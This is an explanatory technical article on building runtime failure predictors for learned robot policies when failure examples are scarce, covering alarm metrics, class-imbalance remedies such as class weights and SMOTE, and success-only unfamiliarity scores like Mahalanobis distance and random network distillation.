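# Training robot failure predictors when real failure examples are scarce or dangerous

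## What a failure predictor does and why failures are hard to collect

A failure predictor is a model that scores a robot's attempt at a task while the attempt is still running and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. Often the alarm asks a human to take control. Engineers want such models because neural networks now control many robot arms, and nobody can list beforehand all the situations in which a network will produce a bad movement. The obvious way to build a predictor is to train a classifier on many recorded attempts, each labeled a success or a failure, but it is hard to collect enough failures. A good robot rarely fails, some failures break things or hurt people, and new failures may look nothing like the ones already recorded.

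### The policy and the rollout

A policy is the learned controller that turns observations into robot actions. The observations are usually camera images and the positions of the joints and gripper. Most of the policies discussed here are trained by imitation learning, in which people first perform the task, often by steering the arm remotely, and a network learns to produce the movements they made in similar situations. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy, ending in success or failure.

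At each decision step, many of these policies produce an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first few actions, and the policy then produces a new chunk from fresh observations. The chunk is usually a random sample, because demonstrators solve the same problem in different ways. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of grasping an object from the side or from above, and passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A network that learned the average of left and right would drive the arm into the obstacle.

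Diffusion policies and flow-matching policies avoid the average by starting from random noise. A diffusion policy fills an array the size of a chunk with random numbers. A network, given the current observation, estimates the noise in the array, the policy removes part of it, and the process repeats until a usable chunk remains. Flow matching takes a more direct route. During training, engineers blend a demonstrated chunk A with noise Z,

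x = (1 − s)Z + sA, with s between 0 and 1,

and train the network to output the direction A − Z when it receives the blend x, the value of s and the observation. At run time the policy starts from a fresh Z and takes a handful of small steps along the directions that the network outputs.

With either kind, a different draw of noise gives a different chunk, so the same policy can succeed once and fail the next time in the same scene. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, name two causes of failure: an unlucky sample and an out-of-distribution (OOD) observation, meaning one unlike the training data. Their method, FAIL-Detect, scores how unfamiliar the observations are and needs only successful rollouts.

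A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Developers start from a model already trained on images and text and train it further on robot recordings from many tasks, so a single VLA can attempt tasks that nobody demonstrated to it, though less reliably. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure predictor trained on successful and failed VLA rollouts, gives VLA success rates as high as 80 to 90% on tasks from training and 30 to 60% on new ones.

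Suppose a robot arm packs small parts into boxes, and its owner has recorded 60 two-minute rollouts, or two hours of packing. If 57 rollouts succeeded and 3 failed, the base rate (the share of rollouts that fail) is 5%.

### After the alarm

When the alarm sounds, the packing arm can stop, or back up and try again, or the system can call a person. One customer quoted by Physical Intelligence, a company that develops VLAs, already runs order-packing robots with support from a remote intervention team. Takeovers, in which a human assumes control during a rollout, can also provide training data. Experts at Physical Intelligence take over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake, and the company trains the policy on their corrections. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that hands control to a stronger separate policy instead of a human, and only for the steps that the alarm flags.

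A human operator needs time to take over from a robot. If a part will fall in two seconds and the operator needs ten to understand the scene, the takeover will come too late to prevent the fall. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robot control, lists a limit on the handover delay among its requirements and adds that the robot needs a safe way to wait if the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin.

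### Predicting a failure and detecting one

A detector recognises a failure that has already happened. A predictor has a harder job, which Römer and colleagues define as flagging, as early as possible, any situation from which the policy would not complete the task if it kept running until the time limit. Suppose the packing arm's gripper closes off-centre on a part at second 40 and the part slips out at second 55. An alarm at second 45 leaves ten seconds to act, but an alarm at second 57 comes after the part has fallen. Much of the literature calls both jobs "failure detection", so you often can't tell from a method's name which one it does.

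The two jobs can also require different inputs. *ReAP* (2026) uses one model to estimate risk from the current camera view. A second model also takes the action chunk the policy is about to execute, and estimates what the risk will be once the robot has carried it out.

Whether an alarm is early or late depends on when the failure is said to occur, which is partly a matter of convention. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets the failure time at the earliest point where the responsible mistake becomes apparent. If there is no single mistake but a human operator would step in, for instance because the robot is stuck, the failure time is when the operator would do so. A robot that does nothing visibly wrong but runs out of time counts as failing only when the attempt ends, so any alarm before then is early.

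Claims of early warning also need some care. *ActProbe* (2026) reports that alarms computed from the action chunks come before a failure is visually recognisable. But Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, audited rollouts released with several other predictors and concluded that useful warning of the onset of failure has not yet been established. Part of the difficulty is that many test set-ups end a rollout as soon as it succeeds, so failed rollouts run longer and elapsed time alone reveals much about the outcome.

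### Counting catches and false alarms

Most predictors output a score at every step and sound the alarm when the score passes a threshold. One crossing anywhere in the rollout is enough to flag it. Suppose a predictor on the packing arm gives these counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Successful rollouts | 6 | 51 | 57 |

The catch rate is the share of failed rollouts on which the alarm sounds, here 2/3 or 67%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts on which it sounds, here 6/57 or about 11%. Papers usually call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, here 0.78.

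Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. The predictor in the table is right on 53 of 60 rollouts (88%), while an alarm that never sounds is right on 57 (95%) but misses every failure. That alarm's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

Unlike these numbers, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the engineer sets the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every failed rollout scores higher than every successful one. The packing arm has 3 failed rollouts and 57 successful ones, which makes 3 × 57 = 171 pairs. If the three failed rollouts score higher than 57, 54 and 33 of the successful ones, the AUROC is (57 + 54 + 33)/171, or 0.84.

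Whether 0.84 is good enough depends on the consequences of each alarm. Suppose every alarm on the packing arm comes halfway through a rollout and restarts it. The six false alarms waste six minutes of packing that would have succeeded, and the two correct ones save two minutes of packing that would have failed. The owner would save time by switching the predictor off, although one avoided collision could justify keeping it on. *RESCUE* (2026) formalises this comparison as the expected cost per completed task, and derives a break-even false-alarm rate for the stop-and-reset response that engineers can compute from ordinary execution logs.

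### Why failures are scarce

The most obvious reason failures are hard to collect is that they can cause harm. Römer and colleagues argue that engineers often cannot generate examples of failure because doing so would endanger the robot and its surroundings. A packing arm that drops a plastic clip does little damage, but nobody will let the same arm fail thirty times to build a dataset when it is carrying glass or working next to a person.

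Caution also shortens recordings of the failures that do occur. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes physical-robot experiments in which the operator stopped failing attempts early, so each recording included only about two seconds after the failure began. The predictors learned from at most 11 failures on a stove task and 14 on a task with cups, and reached AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.60 in a comparison with simulation. When the researchers cut a simulated dataset down to the same counts, they still got median AUROCs of 0.86 to 1.00. They attribute the gap to the truncated recordings. That is plausible, but the simulated data also came from a different policy and different tasks, which could also explain the gap.

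Collecting failures on real robots also takes operator time. Xu and colleagues tested their method on up to 2,000 rollouts per task setting in simulation but on 50 or fewer with real hardware, citing the human effort that real rollouts require. On one of the real tasks, folding a towel under normal conditions, the policy succeeded in 96% of 50 rollouts, which yielded only two failures.

To show what collecting failures involves, Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot that reset itself gathered about 2,000 trajectories in roughly two hours. The task seems to have been unusually well suited to fast collection. In *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had an arm trace a path through coloured polygons on a flat surface while software disturbed the replayed motion. The arm was easy to reset, and a program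 could label each trajectory by checking which polygons the arm had crossed and in what order. So the robot ran without supervision, at under four seconds per trajectory. In the same two hours, the packing arm yields 60 rollouts and 3 failures, and somebody has to empty the box after each rollout. On their second real task, scooping marbles from one bowl to another, Wang and colleagues found an automatic reset too hard to engineer, so people guided the arm through the failures by hand.

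The dataset behind *SAFE* took a more typical amount of work to collect. *SAFE* ran a VLA on a real arm and recorded 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, for a total of 780. It used a publicly released policy without training it further on its own set-up, which presumably kept failures frequent. At the packing arm's 5% failure rate, collecting 30 failures for one task would take around 600 rollouts, or twenty hours of packing.

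Even a dataset with a fair number of failures can have few examples of each kind. Xu and colleagues show six different outcomes from one policy on one simulated task, putting a square nut on a peg: the nut slips out early or late, lands tilted in one of three ways, or never leaves the table. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* uses ten failure classes, including acting on the wrong object, pressing a button without effect, and "other". In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) describe an industrial dataset recorded at NVIDIA, in which a two-armed robot picks up reels of electronic components, passes them from one arm to the other and stacks them. Of its 80 episodes, 35 failed: 12 missed pickups, 13 slips during pickup and 10 drops during the handover. That is a lot of failures by the standards of the field,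 but only 10 to 13 of each kind.

Failure examples are scarce partly because of how people build datasets. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot datasets, finds that they are strongly biased towards successful demonstrations, and that failed and near-failed attempts are frequently discarded or only coarsely labelled. Keeping those recordings would take little effort, but it would not help someone whose robot hardly ever fails.

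Robots that rarely fail are becoming more common, at least on familiar tasks. The LIBERO benchmark includes a suite of ten long simulated tasks, which researchers usually run 50 times each. At the success rates given in *SAFE*, the VLA OpenVLA fails about 230 of those 500 rollouts, and a stronger one, π0, fails 74. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports a policy that fails 24. Over all four LIBERO suites, that policy fails 48 of 2,000 trials, and on one suite it never fails. Better training can also reduce failures without a new model. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), one improved fine-tuning recipe raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%, which removes about seven in eight failures. *SAFE* dropped a simulated task, picking up a coke can, because the policy succeeded 98% of the time and left too few failures to learn from.

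Weak policies produce plenty of failures, and so do good policies on harder tasks. TurboVLA still fails about 12% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark, and failures in simulation break nothing. The shortage is most severe for real robots that either work well or could do damage, and the owners of these robots have the most need for a warning.

The owner of the packing arm can get a training signal from three sources. A model can learn what normal packing looks like from the 57 successful rollouts and flag departures from it. Engineers can create failures by disturbing the robot in simulation or by generating video of things going wrong. The third source is the 3 real failures, along with any moments when an operator took over to prevent another.

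## How many failures to expect, and what class imbalance does to training

The owner of the packing arm could keep recording until there are enough failures. If a share b of rollouts fail, collecting 100 failures takes about 100/b rollouts. At the arm's base rate of 5%, that is 2,000 rollouts, or 67 hours of packing. If a better policy lowers the base rate to 1%, it takes 10,000 rollouts and 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. *Improving Failure Prediction in Aircraft Fastener Assembly Using Synthetic Data* (Lahr, Savazzi and colleagues, 2025) cites failure rates as low as 0.4% for robotic screwdriving. At that rate, collecting 100 failures takes 25,000 attempts.

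These are averages, and a short recording can easily contain no failures. The chance of seeing none in 60 rollouts is about 5% at the packing arm's base rate (0.95⁶⁰) and 55% at a base rate of 1%. Rare kinds of failure take longest to appear. If one in fifty of the arm's failures is a part sticking to the gripper, that happens in one rollout in 1,000, and the owner needs about 3,000 rollouts, or 100 hours, for a 95% chance of recording it once. By then the owner may well have retrained the policy, and the new policy may fail in other ways.

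### Why a classifier can ignore failures

A predictor that always answers "success" is right on 95% of the packing arm's rollouts, and it would be right on 99% if only 1% of rollouts failed. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-cancer screening case in which a decision tree was right about 97% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that always chose the more common class, which was right 97.68% of the time.

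Training runs into the same problem. Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, and p is the predicted probability of failure. A network that outputs p = 0.5 for everything has an average loss of 0.69. If it outputs 0.05 for everything, the loss drops to 0.20. So the network can remove over 70% of its initial loss by learning the base rate, before it has learned anything about what a failure looks like.

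### How many alarms are real

The base rate also determines how far an operator can trust an alarm. If the catch rate is c and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f).

For a predictor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, 2,000 rollouts would give:

| Base rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
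| 5% | 80 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 46% |
| 1% | 16 of 20 | 99 of 1,980 | 14% |

The predictor is equally good in both rows, but in the second row the operator finds nothing wrong after about six of every seven alarms and may stop taking them seriously. To make half of the alarms real at a 1% base rate, the owner would need to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.8%.

This matters when reading published results because researchers often test on data with far more failures than a working robot produces. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* presents a predictor called VLA-TuG and uses the formula above to calculate a lower bound on the share of alarms that are real. The calculation uses the lowest catch rate and the highest false-alarm rate that the predictor's calibration allows. On one simulated benchmark, where about 58% of rollouts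 failed, a catch rate of at least 35% before the failure and a false-alarm rate of at most 20% give a bound of 71%. At the packing arm's base rate, the same two rates would guarantee only that at least 8% of alarms are real.

### Weights, copies and thresholds

The most direct remedy for imbalance is to make each failure count for more in the loss. *From Data to Decision* (2025), a study of failures in optical networks, gives the usual class weight, n/(k × nᵢ), where n is the number of examples, k the number of classes and nᵢ the number of examples in class i. With 100 failures and 1,900 successes, each failed rollout gets a weight of 2,000/(2 × 100) = 10 and each successful one 0.53, so a failure counts 19 times as much. Zheng, Farahat and Gupta (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Failure Prediction*, put the whole ratio into a single weight:

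L = −[w y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], with w = successes/failures.

The weight can also depend on how severe each failure was. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives example i the weight 1 + λcᵢ, where cᵢ is the severity of its consequences and λ sets how much that severity affects the weight.

Resampling changes the data instead of the loss. Oversampling shows the network each failed rollout 19 times for every time it shows a successful one. On average this has the same effect on the loss as a weight of 19, though the network may start to memorise the repeated failures. Undersampling keeps 100 of the 1,900 successes and discards the other 1,800, which is a lot of data to lose when the robot has so little.

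Focal loss reduces the weight of examples that the network already gets right, whatever their class. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) traces it to a 2017 paper on images in which background vastly outnumbers objects. *Learning to reoptimize* (2026), a paper on production planning in which about 99% of the labels are easy negatives, writes it as

L = −[α(1 − p)^γ y log p + (1 − α)p^γ (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

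where α balances the two classes and γ sets how strongly easy examples fade. With γ = 2, a successful rollout that the network scores at 0.05 has its loss multiplied by 0.05², or 0.0025. A failed rollout with the same score is a bad mistake, and its factor is 0.95², or 0.90. A mislabelled rollout also looks like a bad mistake, so focal loss needs careful labels.

The synthetic minority over-sampling technique (SMOTE) creates new failures by interpolation. It takes a recorded failure xᵢ, picks one of its nearest neighbours among the other failures, xⱼ, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

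x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If one failed grasp had an offset of 12 mm and a force of 3 N, and its neighbour had 20 mm and 5 N, then λ = 0.25 gives a synthetic failure at 14 mm and 3.5 N.

An engineer can also leave the training data alone and move the threshold. Suppose a false alarm costs F, and a missed failure costs M more than one that the alarm catches. If the probability of failure is p, staying silent costs pM on average and sounding the alarm costs (1 − p)F. The alarm is worth sounding when

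p > F/(F + M).

If a false alarm on the packing arm wastes one minute and a missed failure takes 19 minutes to clean up, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. This rule applies to a single decision. If a predictor updates its score throughout a rollout, the score has many chances to cross the threshold, so engineers still have to check the false-alarm rate over whole rollouts.

Class weights and thresholds do much the same job. If the true probability of failure is q, the weighted loss is smallest when

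p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q),

so the network learns to output odds that are w times too high. With w = 19, a rollout with a 5% chance of failing gets a score of 50%. Sounding the alarm at 50% after weighted training is therefore equivalent, for an ideal network, to sounding it at 5% after ordinary training. In other words, the standard class weight amounts to a judgement that a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, though it comes from counting rollouts and nobody need ever have compared the costs.

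On ordinary tabular data, the evidence mostly favours tuning the decision threshold over resampling. In a benchmark by Intharah and colleagues, SMOTE beat training on the original data in 83.5% of comparisons by the geometric mean of the catch rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. By AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, it won only 49.7%. So SMOTE mostly made the classifiers predict the rare class more often, without ranking the examples any better. With two strong methods, random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on the geometric mean, by a median of about 0.04.

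Results on machine failures are less consistent. Zheng and colleagues compared the remedies on the same neural network using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are real. On air-pressure faults in trucks, with 1,000 failures among 60,000 examples, undersampling scored 0.55, a weighted loss 0.61 and SMOTE 0.68. On one set of simulated jet-engine data, undersampling scored highest at 0.61, followed by SMOTE at 0.58 and the weighted loss at 0.57. An engineer can't tell in advance which remedy will work best, and comparing them requires held-out failures.

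Engineers need to set the test data aside before applying any of these remedies. Otherwise, copies of test failures, or points interpolated from them, end up in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of SMOTE applications resample the data before splitting it. They cite an audit that found more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect scores collapsed once the auditors split the data correctly. For robots, all frames from one rollout should also stay on the same side of the split, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

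### Correcting the probabilities

A cost-based threshold only works if the probabilities are right, and resampling makes them wrong. A network trained on equal numbers of failures and successes behaves as if half of all rollouts fail. To correct this, engineers multiply its odds by the real odds of failure and divide by the odds in the training set:

corrected odds = p/(1 − p) × [b/(1 − b)] / [t/(1 − t)],

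where t is the share of failures in the resampled training set. Suppose the packing arm's predictor, trained at t = 0.5, outputs 80%. The odds are 4, the correction divides them by 19, and the result is 0.21, or a probability of 17%. At a 1% base rate the same output would mean 4%. The correction preserves the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same.

This formula assumes that resampling changed how common failures are but not what they look like. Undersampling meets that condition, but SMOTE does not, because its interpolated failures have a different distribution from the real ones. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction on gradient boosting after SMOTE, using five tabular datasets. The correction raised the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.090 to 0.096. Fitting a new mapping from scores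 to probabilities on held-out data cut the error to 0.026.

A robot project may have too few failures for that repair. Liu held back 30% of the training data to fit the mapping, which would be about one failure out of three. The repair may also fall short when data are plentiful, since Intharah and colleagues cite simulations in which recalibration could not always undo the damage. An engineer with few failures is probably better off either training on the natural proportions, or using plain weights or undersampling and then correcting the odds, which requires only an estimate of the base rate.

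Heavy undersampling can also worsen calibration. In one of Liu's datasets, 34 of the 2,417 examples belong to the rare class. Balancing the dataset left about 50 examples for training, and the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training set, since a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly. But such a subsample is practically the same as an undersampled dataset, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed proportions.

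### Interpolating recordings of robots

SMOTE suits tables with a few columns of measurements, where a point between two failures is often a plausible failure too. It works less well on time series. Suppose the packing arm's grip force falls from 10 N to zero at second 40 in one failed rollout and at second 55 in another. The midpoint between the two recordings is 10 N until second 40, 5 N for the next fifteen seconds, and then zero, which is not how a part slips. Images are worse, because the midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure with two half-transparent grippers. Even for tables, *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that SMOTE can create physically impossible combinations of laboratory values.

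The number of inputs is also a problem. Intharah and colleagues found that half of the datasets in the SMOTE papers they audited have nine or fewer features, whereas VLA-TuG reads 6,144 numbers from the policy at every step. They also cite experiments on data with many features, in which SMOTE shrank the variability of the rare class and did little to stop most classifiers favouring the common one. For images, some researchers interpolate between a network's internal features instead of between pixels. Another approach is to train the network on data in its natural proportions and then retrain only its last part, the classifier, on balanced samples. Many robot failure predictors are already close to this set-up because they are small classifiers on top of a policy's internal features.

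Lahr and colleagues tried SMOTE on force recordings from a robot arm that screws collars onto aircraft fasteners. Their dataset has 479 attempts, of which 306 ended with the collar mounted, 112 with it not mounted and 61 with it jammed. They aligned the recordings at the moment of first contact, which should reduce the timing problem. They then trained five kinds of network, with and without the rotation angle as an extra input, on four versions of the data. One was the original, one added class weights, one used SMOTE to bring every class up to 243 training examples, and the last used it to reach 972 per class. Averaging their results over the ten combinations of network and input gives:

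| Training data | Share of jams recognised (lowest to highest) | Share of "mounted" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | 0.81 |
| Class weights | 0.36 (0.01 to 0.81) | 0.70 |
| SMOTE, 243 per class | 0.32 (0 to 0.92) | 0.84 |
| SMOTE, 972 per class | 0.23 (0 to 0.75) | 0.85 |

On the original data, nine of the ten combinations recognised no jams at all, so rebalancing clearly helped. Lahr and colleagues conclude that SMOTE is more effective and more stable than class weights. The claim about stability is fair for "mounted" predictions. For jams, however, class weights did slightly better on average, and the results with SMOTE were erratic. The best network recognised 92% of jams with 243 examples per class but 25% with 972, and another fell from 75% to zero. With a fifth of the data held out, these percentages are based on only about 12 jams, so a few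 cases can change them a lot. Using four times as much synthetic data brought no general improvement, which is unsurprising because all of it lies between the same 49 or so recorded jams.

### Real failures and labels in video

Two industrial projects from 2026 suggest what matters more than the ratio of failures to successes. Both train detectors, which are models that recognise a failure in camera images as it happens. Both report average precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient.

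The first is the reel-stacking robot at NVIDIA. Before adding any of their generated videos, Santhosh and colleagues trained two detectors on real recordings alone, with the same 105 moments of active failure in each:

| | 1:1 sampling | 5:1 sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Moments without failure | 105 | 525 |
| Training updates | 135 | 400 |
| Failure events caught | 21 of 36 | 28 of 36 |
| Average precision | 0.31 | 0.41 |
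| Failure-free episodes with a false alarm | 4 of 41 | 5 of 41 |

The 5:1 detector gave each failure moment five times the weight in the loss, so the two classes counted equally, as they did at 1:1. But it also trained on a wider variety of normal work, with 420 extra moments, and for almost three times as many updates. Either difference could explain the seven extra failures it caught, so the result doesn't show that 5:1 is a better ratio. It does suggest that engineers shouldn't throw away successes merely to balance a dataset.

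The second project, *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), is a monitor built at Siemens. The team first trained a vision-language model on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict what the cameras would show next. They then trained it on labelled episodes from four tasks to recognise the current phase of the work (such as picking or placing), completion and failure, with extra weight on the rare failure examples. When they went from 52 labelled episodes to 100, phase accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.6%, while average precision for failures rose from 45.9 to 72.0 on a scale of 100.

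Every moment of every episode is an example of some phase, while failures fill only some moments of some episodes. This would explain why 52 episodes were enough to learn what picking looks like but far from enough to learn failures, even with the extra weight. A competing model, Robometer, did better on failures with 52 episodes (59.4) but worse with 100 (67.7). Its developers had already trained it on failed attempts as well as expert ones, which may be why it did better with fewer episodes.

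Ajith and colleagues also used the same 52 episodes to train two versions of another model, Qwen3-VL. They trained one on only the last moment of each video window, and the other on every labelled moment in the window, with a penalty for predictions that flicker or contradict each other. Average precision for failures rose from 30.3 with the first version to 46.4 with the second. This gain is larger than most of the rebalancing results above, but it comes from only two training runs per version.

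### Imbalance among kinds of failure

Some types of failure are also much more common than others. On the real robot used to test VLA-TuG, 254 of 399 rollouts failed. Of these, 144 (56.7%) were grasping failures and only 3 (1.2%) involved acting on the wrong object, while three of the ten failure types never occurred. The mix also depends on the tasks. On one simulated benchmark with the same type of policy, acting on the wrong object was the most common failure, at 37.0%, and grasping failures made up only 9.0%. An engineer who balances failures against successes can therefore still train a predictor that detects little besides bad grasps.

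VLA-TuG identifies the kind of failure as well as raising an alarm, and it handles class imbalance in two ways. For training, it weights the loss so that each kind counts equally. For evaluation, it merges the rarest kinds until each group holds at least 5% of failures, then averages accuracy over the groups. On real-robot tasks seen in training, accuracy was 54%, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common group. On new tasks, it was only 22%. Merging makes the measurement steadier but hides how well the predictor does on the rarest kinds, which may include the most expensive failures.

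Class weights can't help with a kind of failure that nobody has recorded, because it contributes nothing to the loss at any weight. Oversampling has no example of it to copy. SMOTE only produces points between known failures, such as a missed pickup and a dropped part, and those points don't represent a new kind of failure. Lowering the threshold only makes the predictor more sensitive to what it already scores as risky. If the packing arm's three failures were all off-centre grasps, a predictor trained on them might still catch a part that sticks to the gripper if the network represents the two similarly, but it wasn't trained to do so.

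## Scoring how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, using successful rollouts only

A success-only score is a risk score fitted only on successful rollouts, such as the packing arm's 57. It can react to a part sticking to the gripper even if no recording shows that happening. But it measures how unfamiliar a scene is, not how likely the robot is to fail.

### From camera images to a score

Almost every score of this kind follows the same procedure. A neural network, the encoder, summarises each camera image as a list of numbers called features. These features and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper together form the observation. The engineer fits a model to observations from successful rollouts. While the robot works, the model scores how unfamiliar each new observation is.

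In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues use the policy's own encoder. Each observation covers the last two time steps and contains 274 numbers for simulated one-arm tasks and 6,732 for one of the real two-arm tasks. The researchers fit the scores on the human demonstrations that trained the policy and reserve the policy's own successful rollouts for setting the threshold.

A policy doesn't move exactly as a person does, so its successful rollouts might also look unfamiliar. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Their median peak score was 2.2 to 8.4% lower on successful policy rollouts than on demonstrations held back from training, so the switch from human to policy motion didn't raise scores there.

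### Distance from recorded successes

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest recorded success,

s(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖²,

where x is the new observation and the xᵢ are the recorded ones. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, use a version of it as a baseline. They first compress the observations with an autoencoder, a network trained to squeeze its input into fewer numbers and rebuild it. Nearest-neighbour distance assumes nothing about the shape of the data, but it gives a millimetre of gripper opening the same importance as a newton of force.

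Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation against the normal variation:

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the successful observations and Σ their covariance matrix. Suppose the packing arm's gripper normally opens to 40 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and grips with 10 N, with a standard deviation of 0.5 N. If the two vary independently, an opening of 44 mm at the usual force scores (4/2)² = 4, and a force of 12 N at the usual opening scores (2/0.5)² = 16. Plain squared distance would give 16 and 4, which makes the harmless deviation look like the worse one. The full matrix also accounts for correlations. If wide parts normally need a firm grip, a wide opening with a weak grip scores high even though each value is ordinary by itself.

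*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) applies this distance to the features just before a VLA's last layer. Those features also depend on the random noise from which the policy starts an action chunk, so the method computes them with one fixed noise sample. It keeps a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk and uses the largest distance as the score. Fitting requires no further training, only one pass over the VLA's fine-tuning data, which took about an hour for one real task. On the same features, neither RND nor logpZO (both explained below) did better on average, by a measure that gives higher scores to alarms that are both correct and early. An engineer who already has good features can start with this distance.

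How well the method works depends on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that perturbs the LIBERO tasks, the area under the precision-recall curve (a metric similar to average precision) was 0.87 with one VLA and 0.64 with another. Some of that gap may come from different base rates.

A single mean also suits some tasks badly. The packing arm spends part of its time above the parts tray and part above the box, and the mean of those observations is a place between them where it rarely stops. Principal component analysis (PCA) with k-means allows for several normal situations. PCA finds the directions in which successful observations vary most and keeps only the coordinates along those directions. The k-means algorithm then sorts the observations into k clusters, and the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre,

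s(x) = minⱼ ‖Wx − cⱼ‖,

where W is the PCA projection and the cⱼ are the centres. Xu and colleagues use 64 clusters. The weakness is that PCA discards directions in which successes hardly vary, and a failure may show up in exactly those directions.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces distance with the error of a network. The engineer creates a target network with random weights and never trains it. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on successful data. The score is the remaining mismatch,

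s(O, A) = ‖f_target(O, A) − f_predictor(O, A)‖²,

where O is the observation and A the action chunk. The target's outputs mean nothing in themselves. They are useful because the predictor has learned to match them only on inputs like those in its training data, so the mismatch tends to grow elsewhere. Since the version in FAIL-Detect also takes the action chunk, it can flag a familiar scene in which the policy is about to make an unusual movement. A lot depends on the design of the networks: if the predictor generalises too well, it will match the target on failures too.

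### Likelihood, and mapping an observation back to noise

Another approach is to estimate the probability density of successful observations and treat a low density as a warning. A normalizing flow does this with an invertible network g that turns observations into Gaussian noise. The density of an observation x follows from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p_noise(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|.

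The first term is high when g(x) lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around x. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) conditions a flow on the robot's state, so that the score depends on whether the objects' motion fits what the robot is doing.

Xu and colleagues test a score of this kind, called lopO. For their type of flow, the correction term is an integral along the whole path from observation to noise, which is hard to estimate when an observation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Their new score, logpZO, drops the correction and uses only the noise.

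To compute logpZO, the engineer first trains a flow-matching network. It works in the opposite direction to a flow-matching policy, from data to noise. Training blends a successful observation O with Gaussian noise Z,

x = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1,

and teaches the network f to output the direction Z − O from x and s. For a new observation, the method starts at s = 0, takes one step in the direction the network gives, and scores the squared length of the result:

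Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Ẑ‖².

With the single step in Xu and colleagues' detailed recipe, a perfectly trained network would give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation. At s = 0 the input contains no noise, so it carries no information about which Z was drawn during training. The output with the smallest average error is then the mean of Z − O, which is −O, so Ẑ = O − O = 0. Xu and colleagues explain the score differently, saying that Ẑ looks like a Gaussian sample when the observation is familiar, so an unusually long Ẑ suggests an anomaly. That would be true if the method followed the flow in many small steps from s = 0 to s = 1, as their main description has it.

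The one-step score is still useful because the network has not learned to output −O on unfamiliar observations, so its output there can differ greatly from −O. But the score is closer to RND, with −O in place of the random target, than to a likelihood.

### How the scores compare in FAIL-Detect

Xu and colleagues compared these scores on four simulated tasks: putting a square nut on a peg, moving a can between bins, assembling a frame from several parts, and passing a hammer from one arm to another. They ran each task normally and with a camera that jumped up 10 cm early in the rollout. They also tested two tasks on real hardware. In one, two arms folded a red towel. In the other, one arm righted a fallen cup while the other wiped up the spill. To make the folding harder, a person pulled at the towel between folds, or the rollout began with a crumpled towel and a blue spatula that was not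 in the training data. To make the spill task harder, they used a green towel, while the training data had only white and grey ones.

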